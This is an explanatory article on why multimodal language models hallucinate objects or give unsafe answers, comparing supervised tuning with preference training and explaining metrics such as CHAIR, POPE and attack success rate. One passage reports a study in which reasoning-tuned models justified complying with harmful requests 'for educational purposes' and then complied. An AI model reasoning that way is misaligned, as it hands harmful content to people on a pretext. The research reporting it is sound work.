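# Hallucinated and unsafe outputs of multimodal models after supervised tuning alone: what the surveys found

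## How multimodal models are trained and what counts as a hallucinated or unsafe output

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text, and sometimes video or audio, and answers in text. A user can show it a photograph and ask how many people are in it, or what a road sign means. Papers also call these models MLLMs (multimodal large language models), LVLMs (large vision-language models) or VLMs. Like text chatbots, they sometimes comply with harmful requests and repeat social stereotypes. They also sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, a fault that text chatbots do not share.

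Researchers have proposed many causes of hallucinated and unsafe outputs, including weak image encoders, faulty training data and a missing stage of training. Developers of text chatbots typically finish by training them on human judgments of which answer is better, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* that most multimodal models have not gone through this stage. Whether its absence matters depends on what each stage teaches a model and how researchers decide whether an answer is hallucinated or unsafe.

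### Encoder, connector, language model

Most of these models combine an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder, already trained on images, turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each summarising one patch. The connector converts those vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them with the user's question and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

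LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a simple example. Its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14 and its language model is Vicuna, an open chatbot. The connector is a single matrix W that multiplies the encoder's output Z. The language model receives the result, H = W · Z, as a sequence of vectors with the same dimension as its word vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this sequence as a short run of "visual words" in front of the written instruction.

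*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also describes other designs. Some connectors use a fixed set of learned queries to pull information out of the image, but lose some fine detail, and one model, Fuyu-8B, has no separate encoder. In the common design, further training of the language model cannot recover a detail that the encoder has dropped.

### From captions to example answers

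Multimodal models are usually trained in three stages: pre-training on captions, supervised tuning and preference training. The language model has already been through a much larger pre-training on text alone, so the caption stage only teaches the parts to work together. LLaVA's developers turned each of 595,000 image–caption pairs into a request for a brief description, with the original caption as the answer. They then adjusted the projection matrix W on this data and left the encoder and language model unchanged.

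Next comes supervised tuning, or instruction tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to a wider range of instructions. LLaVA's developers used 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. They now updated the language model along with W, but still left the encoder unchanged. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers as if it could see each picture, though it received only human-written captions and the coordinates of the objects in the picture.

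Developers vary this recipe considerably. Some skip the caption stage, as *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) does, citing earlier work in which a single tuning stage gave better results. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) also counts encoder training as a stage, which makes reinforcement learning the fourth, and its developers postponed that stage for their own model. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) compares several models, including one built on Llama-3.1 whose language weights stay unchanged throughout multimodal training.

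That last case shows that "supervised tuning alone" is ambiguous, because the phrase describes only the multimodal part of the training. The language model inside may have learned to refuse harmful requests before developers attached an encoder to it. An unsafe answer to a picture could then mean either that nobody taught the model to refuse when a picture is present, or that the tuning weakened refusals it had already learned, and these two problems call for different remedies. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, call this weakening catastrophic forgetting and say that it gets worse as developers update more of the model's parameters.

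### What the supervised loss rewards

Training works by lowering a number, the loss. For one example whose answer has n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the supervised loss is

loss = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to n.

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the example's next token, given the image, the instruction and the example's earlier tokens. The sum includes only answer tokens. The caption stage uses the same objective, as *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out, but updates a different set of parameters.

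The loss reaches zero when the model gives every token of the example answer a probability of 1, so training rewards reproducing that answer. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains this in terms of reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. The paper shows that the supervised update is equivalent to one in which an answer earns 1 if it matches the example exactly and 0 otherwise, with extra weight on examples that the model finds unlikely. A correct paraphrase earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. The paper offers this as a theoretical interpretation, since supervised tuning doesn't involve sampling answers from the model.

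The loss formula has no separate penalty for naming an absent object, as an invented example shows. Suppose a photograph shows a bowl of apples, and the example answer is "A bowl of apples." After "A bowl of", two models both give "apples" a probability of 0.5. The first model gives the other 0.5 to "fruit", which would be true, and the second gives it to "oranges", which are not in the picture. The loss at that token is −log 0.5, about 0.69, for both. Training does lower the probability of "oranges", because "apples" can only gain what other words lose, but it lowers the probability of "fruit" just as much.

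The example answer can also be wrong. If GPT-4, working from captions, had written "A bowl of apples and oranges", the loss would reward the model for naming the oranges. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, report that LLaVA's data pipeline occasionally produced answers that did not fit the image, and that automatic filters could not easily remove them. So a hallucination in a model that had only supervised tuning may come from the data rather than the method.

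The missing penalty does not have to come from human preferences either. *ESREAL* (2024) describes a training method that automatically detects absent objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations and penalizes the tokens responsible. A smaller change is to give some tokens more weight during tuning. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, compared each token's probability given the clean image with its probability given an image almost buried in noise, and found that most generated tokens barely depended on the image. They then tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B with more weight on tokens that became more likely under noise, and a sentence-level hallucination rate fell from 57.0% to 48.8% on one dataset and from 54.2% to 51.2% on another. Their explanation looks less secure than the drop itself, because on the first dataset, putting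 the weight on tokens that depend on the image also lowered the rate, to 52.2%.

### Training on preferences

Preference training starts from the tuned model and uses answers that the model wrote itself. In the version that Sun and colleagues built for LLaVA, crowdworkers saw an image, a conversation and two candidate answers. They were told to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these preferences from 10,000 comparisons, which cost about $3,000. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the multimodal model towards answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of better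 and worse answers. In both methods, an answer that names an absent object can lose to one that does not, which gives the model a signal that the supervised loss lacks. That signal depends on the accuracy of the judge, and in early runs by Sun and colleagues the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations. Results also differ between methods. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) measured how far preference training had shifted the probability of real and of hallucinated objects, using 500 captions with 3,711 mentions of objects, 534 of them hallucinated. Only one model, RLAIF-V, separated the two by a large margin.

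### The failures and how researchers count them

The examples in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object hallucination | The answer names something that the image does not show | "A dog is asleep on the sofa", when the sofa is empty |
| Attribute hallucination | The object is there, but its colour, number, material or action is wrong | "Two red cars", when both are blue |
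| Relation hallucination | The objects are there, but the relation between them is wrong | "The cup is on the book", when it stands beside it |
| Unsafe output | The answer supplies harmful content that the model should withhold | Working instructions for a bomb |
| Refusal rate | The share of harmful requests that the model declines | It declines 40 of 100 requests: 40% |
| Attack success rate | The share of harmful requests that get an answer judged harmful | It gives harmful answers to 45 of the same 100: 45% |
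| Social bias | A systematic difference in answers that depends on the apparent gender, race or age of the person shown | "Doctor" for a man in a white coat, "nurse" for a woman in the same coat |

The three kinds of hallucination used here come from Bai and colleagues. Some hallucinations occur when the question assumes something false. When Sun and colleagues showed LLaVA a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and asked for the rider's gender, LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman.

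Omissions do not normally count as hallucinations. Bai and colleagues mention missing objects as a failure, but studies of object hallucination concentrate on false statements, partly because people mind those more. A model can therefore improve its score by saying less. One method that Shen and colleagues compared teaches a model to end its answers sooner. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, it cut the hallucination rate from 57.0% to 24.4%, but it also cut the average length of a description by almost half, and the share of objects in the image that the descriptions mentioned fell from 78.7% to 66.9%.

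Whether an output counts as unsafe depends on whose list of forbidden behavior is used. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a widely cited set of test requests with images, takes its 13 scenarios from the usage policies of OpenAI and of Meta's Llama-2. They include illegal activity, hate speech and malware, but also legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations, which many people would not call harmful. When the requests came without images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers counted as attack successes for about 5% of the requests about illegal activity and about 92% of those for financial advice. An average over all 13 scenarios therefore depends as much on which scenarios were chosen as on the model.

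Refusal rate and attack success rate do not have to add up to 100%. In the table's example, the model neither refused nor gave a harmful answer to 15 requests, perhaps because it misread the image or went off topic. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of text-only models, reports refusals separately to distinguish models that are safe because they refuse from models that comply harmlessly. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025), a benchmark built on memes, also measures the share of requests in which the model carries out the task.

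Refusal and harm rates also depend on how outputs are judged. The denoiser study identifies refusals largely by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", so it could count an answer that apologizes and then complies as a refusal. To judge harm, the meme benchmark uses the WildGuard classifier, and MM-SafetyBench uses GPT-4. If one paper reports a 40% attack success rate and another reports 50%, the difference may come from the judges rather than the models.

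Social bias is harder to detect than the other failures because it can't be identified from a single answer. Calling one woman in a white coat a nurse may be a mistake, or even correct. Researchers have to compare a model's answers across many pictures that differ as little as possible except in the person's apparent group. Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to biases that models learn from their training data.

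### What a literature survey can show

A literature survey gathers published work, sorts it and looks for patterns. It is good evidence that a failure is widespread, because it combines reports from many laboratories about many models, and it is a good guide to the explanations researchers take seriously. It is much weaker evidence about causes, because surveys seldom include controlled comparisons of their own.

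In the survey by Bai and colleagues, for example, the larger table lists about 40 models and variants, but most of its cells are empty, and according to a note, the numbers come from the benchmarks' original papers. Rankings also differ between benchmarks. In the smaller table, which covers free-form answers, MiniGPT-4 is well ahead of InstructBLIP on one benchmark (61.4 against 35.5) and well behind it on another (0.57 against 0.81).

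Even a seemingly clean difference between two rows of the table is hard to interpret. On a yes-or-no test of whether an object is present, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scores 66.98 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scores 79.26. But their language models differ in size, and for LLaVA-1.5 the developers also raised the image resolution and added question-and-answer data written by people, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers have to give a copy of one tuned model the extra stage and test both versions on the same questions.

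Surveys sometimes include new measurements. For example, Ye and colleagues ran their own safety evaluation of Janus-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testing one finished model shows how it behaves but cannot show which stage of its training caused that behavior.

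## The 2025 survey of multimodal alignment and its claim about supervised tuning

Yu and colleagues published their survey of preference training for multimodal models in March 2025. They describe it as the first survey on the subject, and they sort several dozen training methods by application, data and test benchmarks. In the introduction, they write that state-of-the-art multimodal models have rarely gone through a "rigorous alignment stage" such as RLHF or DPO. They say these models typically stop at supervised tuning, with problems of truthfulness, safety and agreement with human preferences inadequately addressed. In the background chapter, they extend this claim to most multimodal models.

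As evidence, the survey cites the papers that introduced six openly released models (Qwen2-VL, Molmo, InternVL 1.5, NVLM, Pixtral 12B and VITA-1.5). It does not test these models for hallucinated or unsafe outputs, give the number of models checked, or define "rigorous". The six examples show that capable models were released without a rigorous alignment stage, but not how rare that stage was. Several contributors to the survey also worked on VITA-1.5, so they had first-hand knowledge of that model. Several also built MM-RLHF, a preference dataset, which gives them a stake in the value of preference training.

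### Models with and without a preference stage

Elsewhere in the survey, Yu and colleagues describe models that did go through a preference stage. The table lists these models alongside the six they cite and one newer model.

| Model | Year | Preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, Molmo, InternVL 1.5, NVLM, Pixtral 12B | 2024 | No rigorous stage, according to Yu and colleagues |
| VITA-1.5 | 2025 | No rigorous stage, according to Yu and colleagues |
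| xGen-MM (BLIP-3) | 2024 | Yes, aimed at hallucination, helpfulness and safety |
| InternVL2-8B-MPO | 2024 | Yes, aimed mainly at reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2025 | Yes, DPO on image–text and text-only data |
| ZAYA1-VL-8B | 2026 | No, its developers postponed reinforcement learning |

Qwen2.5-VL is the direct successor of Qwen2-VL, so one of the six model families had already gained a preference stage when the survey appeared. The InternVL family had gained one too, at least in one variant. The claim is therefore best read as describing models from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. ZAYA1-VL-8B shows that some developers still release models without reinforcement learning, but one release is little evidence of how common this is. The only reliable way to tell how a newer model was trained is to check its technical report.

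A preference stage also doesn't have to target hallucination or safety. Yu and colleagues report that the DPO phase of Qwen2.5-VL improved reasoning and performance on particular tasks, and that the method behind the InternVL variant uses preference data about reasoning. A model can go through such a stage without being trained on a comparison between a refusal and a harmful answer.

### The argument from memorisation

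In the introduction, Yu and colleagues mention the missing preference stage and the remaining problems together, without saying that one caused the other. They argue briefly for a connection in the background chapter. They write that supervised tuning tends to make a model memorise its training data, and that the preference stage, which typically involves reinforcement learning, is "crucial for generalizing to unseen domains". They do not state the link between these claims, which is that users will show a model pictures and requests that its examples did not cover, and a model that has only memorised will fail on them.

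The survey cites a single paper for its point about memorisation, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In it, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open multimodal model from Meta, on two tasks with exact rules. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt includes the new values. In V-IRL, the model has to follow written directions through real street views. The training directions are compass directions such as "northeast", while the test uses relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks also have a text-only version.

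Two further tests change the images but not the rules. In one, the model trains on cards with black suits and is tested on red ones. In the other, it trains on routes in New York and is tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

Chu and colleagues began with some supervised tuning, then compared more supervised tuning with reinforcement learning from that same starting point, using equal amounts of computation. A program checked each answer and set the reward. In the card game, a correct equation earned 5 points, a legal equation with the wrong result lost 1 and most illegal ones lost 3. After a failure the model saw the program's message and could try again, up to five times in all.

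| Test | Starting model | More supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as a picture, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Cards as a picture, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with pictures, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
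| Navigation with pictures, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

All six comparisons favour reinforcement learning, but some of the figures are easy to misread. The percentages for new cities come from 18 routes, of which the model completed 3 before further training, 2 after extra supervised tuning and 14 after reinforcement learning. The navigation figures for new direction words measure single steps. On whole routes with pictures, neither method got the model above 1%.

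Reinforcement learning also depended on the supervised tuning before it. When Chu and colleagues skipped that stage in the card game, every run failed because the model's output rambled and the program could not find an answer to score. When they started from a model with far too much supervised tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance on the new rule.

### From card games to hallucination and safety

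Chu and colleagues found that the model read the four cards in the picture more accurately with more reinforcement learning and less accurately with more supervised tuning. This is their closest result, since they did not measure invented objects in descriptions or answers to harmful requests. They suspect that supervised tuning fits the many arithmetic tokens and neglects the few that name the cards. That would matter for hallucination, since most tokens in a description also depend only weakly on the image, but they left the idea for future work.

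The reward function took off an extra 1.5 points whenever the model misread the cards, so reinforcement learning directly penalised misreading. This penalty is a simpler possible explanation for some of the improvement in card reading, which Chu and colleagues treat as a by-product of better generalisation.

The penalty was possible because the program had a record of which cards were on the table. An ordinary photograph comes with no such record, and whether a request is harmful is partly a matter of judgment, so preference training has to rely on a fallible judge.

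The training method usually differs as well. According to Yu and colleagues, current preference training for multimodal models relies on DPO. For one pair of answers, the basic DPO loss is

loss = − log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊) / π₀(y₊) ) − log( π(y₋) / π₀(y₋) ) ] ).

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π(y) is the probability the model now gives an answer, given the image and the question, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this stage. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

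This formula does not require the model to attempt a task and learn from the outcome. Both answers may even come from other models. For example, the answers in VLFeedback, a dataset of 80,000 examples in the survey, come from 12 models. Chu and colleagues did not test DPO. Their results support reinforcement learning with a reliable checker on tasks with exact rules, and extending them to DPO on photographs and harmful requests needs separate evidence. The survey also lists VLGuard, a safety remedy that uses further supervised tuning and has no preference stage.

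### When supervised tuning does generalise

Later studies directly challenge the claim about memorisation. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card experiment with text-only models and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Like Chu and colleagues, they mostly saw performance collapse when the instructions changed. To find out why, they built a fake test in which the prompt contained new commands but the scoring still followed the old ones. Success rates on the fake test were close to those on the training task for Sokoban and, with one of the two models, for the card game.

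The models could therefore still play, but they ignored the instructions because these had never changed during training. Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions in training. In Sokoban they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with a new set of random words for each example, and in the card game they gave the face cards many different values. Each prompt stated the current rule. Performance on unseen instructions improved markedly, with the same loss function as before.

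Chu and colleagues had also tried more varied data in the card game, without success, and concluded that supervised tuning itself was at fault. But the variety came from failed attempts and the checking program's messages, not from different rules. Training on many kinds of mistakes under one rule still doesn't require a model to use the rule. This makes the two findings compatible and weakens the conclusion that supervised tuning is inherently at fault.

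Varied instructions were not enough for harder puzzles, with larger grids or a fifth card. Lin and colleagues added worked reasoning to the examples, and the combination matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. But that reasoning came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, with its wrong answers filtered out. Supervised tuning could pass on what reinforcement learning had found, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. Lin and colleagues caution that they tested only decision-making tasks, not open-ended writing.

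Work on multimodal models also suggests that the training data matters. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised tuning in vision-language models, but proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the supervised examples. In text-only reasoning, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* that training on examples from the model DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave a much lower training loss than training on examples from gpt-oss-120b, but worse results on new problems.

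Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) address truthfulness and safety in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They tuned text-only models, which had been pre-trained but not instruction-tuned, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the models had improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere, and they had become worse on some tests. After eight passes, most of the losses had turned into gains. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that supervised tuning does not generalise.

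Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 54.7% to 72.8% on HaluEval, a test of truthfulness in text. When Ren and colleagues instead used a mathematics dataset with poorer solutions, the science score fell to 38.4% and HaluEval rose only to 62.7%. Some of the gain on HaluEval may come from the model learning to answer questions in the expected form, since it started with no instruction tuning. But the loss function was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference in results between the datasets.

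After the training, however, the models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. In their reasoning they gave justifications such as "for educational purposes" and then provided the harmful answer. Safety declined much more when the training examples included the long reasoning than when they contained only the final solution, so Ren and colleagues attribute the decline to the habits of reasoning rather than to the mathematics.

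This is a problem for the survey's argument that better generalisation is the way to make models both more truthful and safer. The models here applied what they had learned to new situations, including a way of reasoning that justified complying. The experiments involved no images, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a multimodal model.

### Better examples instead of another stage

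*OmniAlign-V*, by Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), is the most direct multimodal test of whether better supervised data can provide some of the benefits of preference training. They argue that the usual supervised data consists of simple questions with short, factual answers, which teach a model little about what people want from a conversation. They used GPT-4o to generate about 200,000 examples with open-ended questions and longer answers. Some ask for background knowledge or creative writing, some concern charts and posters, and some impose conditions such as a maximum sentence length.

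They then trained the same architecture, LLaVA-NeXT, once on an ordinary set of 778,000 examples and once on that set's image data mixed with OmniAlign-V. They compared the results on two benchmarks. On MM-AlignBench, their own set of 252 questions, GPT-4o judges whether a model's answer is better than one from Claude 3 Sonnet. WildVision uses the same kind of comparison. The table gives the win rates for the version built on the language model InternLM2.5-7B, with and without a DPO stage that used OmniAlign-V answers as the preferred ones.

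| Training | MM-AlignBench | WildVision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples, as reported in the main comparison | 20.6% | 23.4% |
| Ordinary examples, as reported in the DPO comparison | 9.5% | 30.4% |
| Ordinary examples, then DPO | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Mixture with OmniAlign-V | 57.1% | 29.6% |
| Mixture with OmniAlign-V, then DPO | 64.3% | 41.8% |

On MM-AlignBench, the better examples in OmniAlign-V raised the win rate by at least 36 points, while DPO added 7 points on top of them and less than 2 without them. On WildVision, DPO added 12 points after OmniAlign-V. The examples themselves added about 6 points if the correct baseline is 23.4%, but lowered the score by almost 1 point if it is 30.4%. They raised the score of a larger version, built on Qwen2.5-32B, from 25.2% to 40.2% without preference training.

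The content of the preference data mattered too. InternVL2-8B won about 31% of comparisons on MM-AlignBench. The variant with preference training for reasoning won 40.1%, while the original model won 64.7% after DPO with the OmniAlign-V data. The two methods differ in their losses as well as their data, but the gap suggests that knowing a model had preference training is not enough to predict how it will answer.

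These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o more directly than agreement with people, because GPT-4o wrote much of the training data, judged the answers, and drafted the benchmark's questions, which human experts then reviewed. The scores also do not measure hallucination or safety. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the older style of answer has 85 words and the OmniAlign-V answer has 268, which leaves more room for both useful detail and invented objects.

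They also found that supervised tuning on images can damage a language model's existing abilities. On AlpacaEval, a text-only test of open-ended answers, InternLM2.5-7B scored 27.58 before they turned it into a multimodal model with the ordinary examples and 4.22 after. Qwen2-7B scored 24.47, while its multimodal counterpart, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 3.85. They suspect catastrophic forgetting, a term Ye and colleagues also apply to weakened refusals.

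Zhao and colleagues tried to repair the damage by adding better text-only examples to the training mixture. This improved the model's answers to text questions but not to questions about images. On AlpacaEval, which is text-only, the win rate against GPT-3.5 rose from 31.7% to as much as 75.2%, while the win rate on WildVision, which uses images, fell from 18.4% to 16.8%.

### Gaps in the data and the evaluation

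Yu and colleagues acknowledge that preference training, too, lacks good data. They know of no public, fully human-annotated multimodal dataset with more than 200,000 examples. The human-annotated sets in their overview have 1,400 examples (RLHF-V), 10,000 (LLaVA-RLHF), 16,000 (M-HalDetect) and 120,000 (MM-RLHF). The largest sets rely on automatic methods, so what this literature calls "human preference" often comes from another model. CLIP-DPO has 750,000 examples, which its developers ranked by a score for how well text and image match, and MMPR has 3.25 million from an automated pipeline.

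Yu and colleagues also report that the existing data has too few examples of tasks such as reading text in images, mathematics and charts. They add that many methods build the better and worse answers mainly from text rather than from the image. When two answers to the same picture differ in style as well as accuracy, a model can learn to prefer a style rather than accuracy.

They also criticise how researchers evaluate preference training. Most studies test only a few areas, such as hallucination, conversation or safety, which makes it hard to tell whether a method works more generally. For example, researchers who report that a model invents fewer objects may not have checked whether it still refuses harmful requests.

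## Hallucination surveys and the yes-or-no object test

Surveys of hallucination offer many explanations besides a missing preference stage. Bai and colleagues, who published their survey in 2024 and revised it in 2025, group them under data, model, training and inference (when a finished model generates answers). Several explanations under data concern the examples used for supervised tuning. If those are right, developers could reduce hallucination by changing the examples without changing the method.

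### Faults in the tuning examples

A language model that never received the images wrote much of the tuning data, including LLaVA's, so some example answers mention objects that aren't in the image. Such errors often remain after manual cleaning, according to another survey, *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* by Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026). Bai and colleagues cite the better results of LLaVA-1.5 as evidence that noisy examples matter, but its developers changed the image resolution as well as the data.

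Tuning data also contains few examples whose right answer is "no". Most of it is conversation about things the image shows, so a model can fit the data by agreeing with whatever a question assumes. Bai and colleagues connect this to yes bias, a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of what the image shows. This explanation is fairly easy to test, because researchers can add the missing examples and tune the same model again.

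Researchers disagree about how detailed the descriptions should be. One paper in the survey argues that training texts leave out positions, attributes and minor objects, so the model never learns to connect such words with parts of the image. Another argues that tuning descriptions contain more detail than the model can detect. If the example answer mentions a small cup that the encoder failed to capture, the model can only match it by guessing. Both could be right, since pre-training captions tend to be short and tuning descriptions long. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, teaching a model to end its answers earlier cut the hallucination rate by more than half. This fits the second argument, but shorter answers also leave less room for hallucinations, whatever their cause.

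The last suspected cause is how often objects, and pairs of objects, appear in the training data. A model trained on many images of kitchens with both a refrigerator and a microwave may report a microwave whenever it detects a refrigerator. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for this pattern in four models, including LLaVA. They used MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs labeled with 80 kinds of object, because developers had built most of the models' tuning data from it.

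On average, 42% to 55% of the objects a model hallucinated in an image were among the ten most common kinds in MSCOCO. If the hallucinated objects were spread evenly over the 80 kinds, the figure would be about 13%. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. These correlations don't show at which stage the models learned the association, because objects that are common in MSCOCO are probably also common in pre-training captions and in ordinary text.

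Guo and colleagues describe a method, HalluciDoctor, that tries to break up such pairs in the tuning data. Several multimodal models first cross-check the examples so that hallucinated phrases can come out. The method then adds the hallucinated object to images and texts where it seldom appears. Suppose the object is a microwave, and it usually appears with a refrigerator. For every other kind of object i, the method computes

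score(i) = [ n* / max(nᵢ, 1) ] · [ mᵢ / n* ].

Here n* is the number of times microwaves and refrigerators appear together, nᵢ is the number of times microwaves appear with object i, and mᵢ is the number of times refrigerators appear with object i. Either factor becomes 1 if its count exceeds n*. With n* = 100, a vase that appears 5 times with microwaves and 40 times with refrigerators scores 20 · 0.4 = 8. A sink that appears 80 times with each scores 1. The method therefore favours adding microwaves to scenes with vases, a plausible but rare combination. Bai and colleagues report that models hallucinate less after training on the corrected data.

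### Faults outside the tuning examples

Other explanations for hallucination would apply even if every tuning example were perfect. A weak image encoder can misclassify or miss an object. Bai and colleagues cite a comparison of three input resolutions within one encoder family, in which higher resolution generally led to fewer hallucinations. The language model is usually much larger than the encoder, and its stored knowledge can override the image, so a model shown a red banana may still describe it as yellow. With a simple connector like LLaVA's, the image vectors also remain quite distinct from the word vectors that the language model was built to process.

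As an answer grows longer, the language model can also draw more on the words it has already generated and less on the image. Some studies also find that a few image tokens receive most of the attention, while tokens that carry the relevant details receive little.

Hallucination is older than instruction tuning. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) tested small captioning models trained on human-written captions. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions named an absent object. One model described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A text-only model ranked "fork" as the most likely next word, while an image-only model did not rank it among its top predictions. The errors of the models that hallucinated most were more like those of a text-only model. Hallucination therefore does not require synthetic examples or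 a large language model, although these captioning models did learn with a supervised loss.

Rohrbach and colleagues also compared supervised training with an early form of reinforcement learning, which rewarded captions for their similarity to human ones, as measured by a score called CIDEr. With reinforcement learning, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose in three of the five architectures tested, fell slightly in one and stayed the same in the other. The largest rise was from 8.4% to 13.6%. They suggest that the reward did not penalise hallucinated objects enough.

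Bai and colleagues give the missing preference stage one sentence in their account of causes, calling it a potential cause. They also mention two objections to the supervised loss, which may suit the spatial structure of images poorly and scores single tokens rather than whole answers. Guo and colleagues divide the causes into the gap between image and text representations, low-quality data, and the language model's own uncertainty, which includes wrong stored knowledge and randomness in choosing words. They don't list a missing preference stage as a cause, but they include preference training among the remedies. The two positions are compatible, because preference training could reduce hallucination even if its absence did not cause it.

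### Counting absent objects in captions

To compare these explanations, researchers need a way to count hallucinations. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

CHAIR per object = number of absent objects named / number of all objects named

CHAIR per caption = number of captions that name an absent object / number of all captions

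Papers write CHAIR per object as CHAIRᵢ (for "instance") and CHAIR per caption as CHAIRₛ (for "sentence"). For example, the invented caption "A woman and a dog sit on a bench beside a bicycle, with a backpack, a bottle, a frisbee and an umbrella" names eight objects. If the frisbee and the umbrella are absent from the image, CHAIRᵢ is 2/8 = 0.25. If nine other captions name 32 objects in total, all of them present, then across all ten captions CHAIRᵢ is 2/40 = 0.05 and CHAIRₛ is 1/10 = 0.10.

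A program does the counting. It turns plurals into singulars, maps synonyms to the 80 MSCOCO kinds (so "player" counts as a person) and avoids counting "hot dog" as a dog. It treats an object as present if it appears in either the annotators' object labels or the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both because, for example, annotators label only dining tables, while caption writers also mention coffee tables. The program ignores objects outside the 80 kinds, so a caption can invent a lamp or a tree without penalty.

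The length and wording of the request strongly affect the measured hallucination rate. Li and colleagues asked five multimodal models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The share of captions with an absent object rose from 32.7% to 62.7% for LLaVA and from 25.4% to 76.8% for mPLUG-Owl. LLaVA named proportionally fewer absent objects than MultiModal-GPT under the first wording (10.5% against 11.1%) but more under the second (18.8% against 18.2%). Researchers now often ask for far longer texts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, requests a detailed description of up to 512 tokens.

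Four older captioning models had hallucinated in only 8.8% to 13.0% of captions, so Li and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning had made the problem worse. But InstructBLIP, which was also instruction-tuned, hallucinated in only 3.7% of its short captions. Li and colleagues suggest that its tuning data helped, because it came from public datasets with short texts rather than from a language model. However, LLaVA's descriptions in the second test were about twelve times as long as InstructBLIP's, so InstructBLIP's lower rate could reflect brevity rather than accuracy.

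### Asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid these problems. Instead of asking for a caption, the researcher asks "Is there a chair in the image?" and reads off a yes or a no. The standard version uses 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three sets of questions, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen:

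| Set | Choice of absent objects | Invented example for a kitchen with a refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any kind that is not in the image | Giraffe |
| Popular | The most common kinds in the whole collection | Person |
| Adversarial | The kinds that most often appear with the objects in the image | Microwave |

The main score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes". With TP for right "yes" answers, FP for wrong "yes" answers and FN for wrong "no" answers,

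F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

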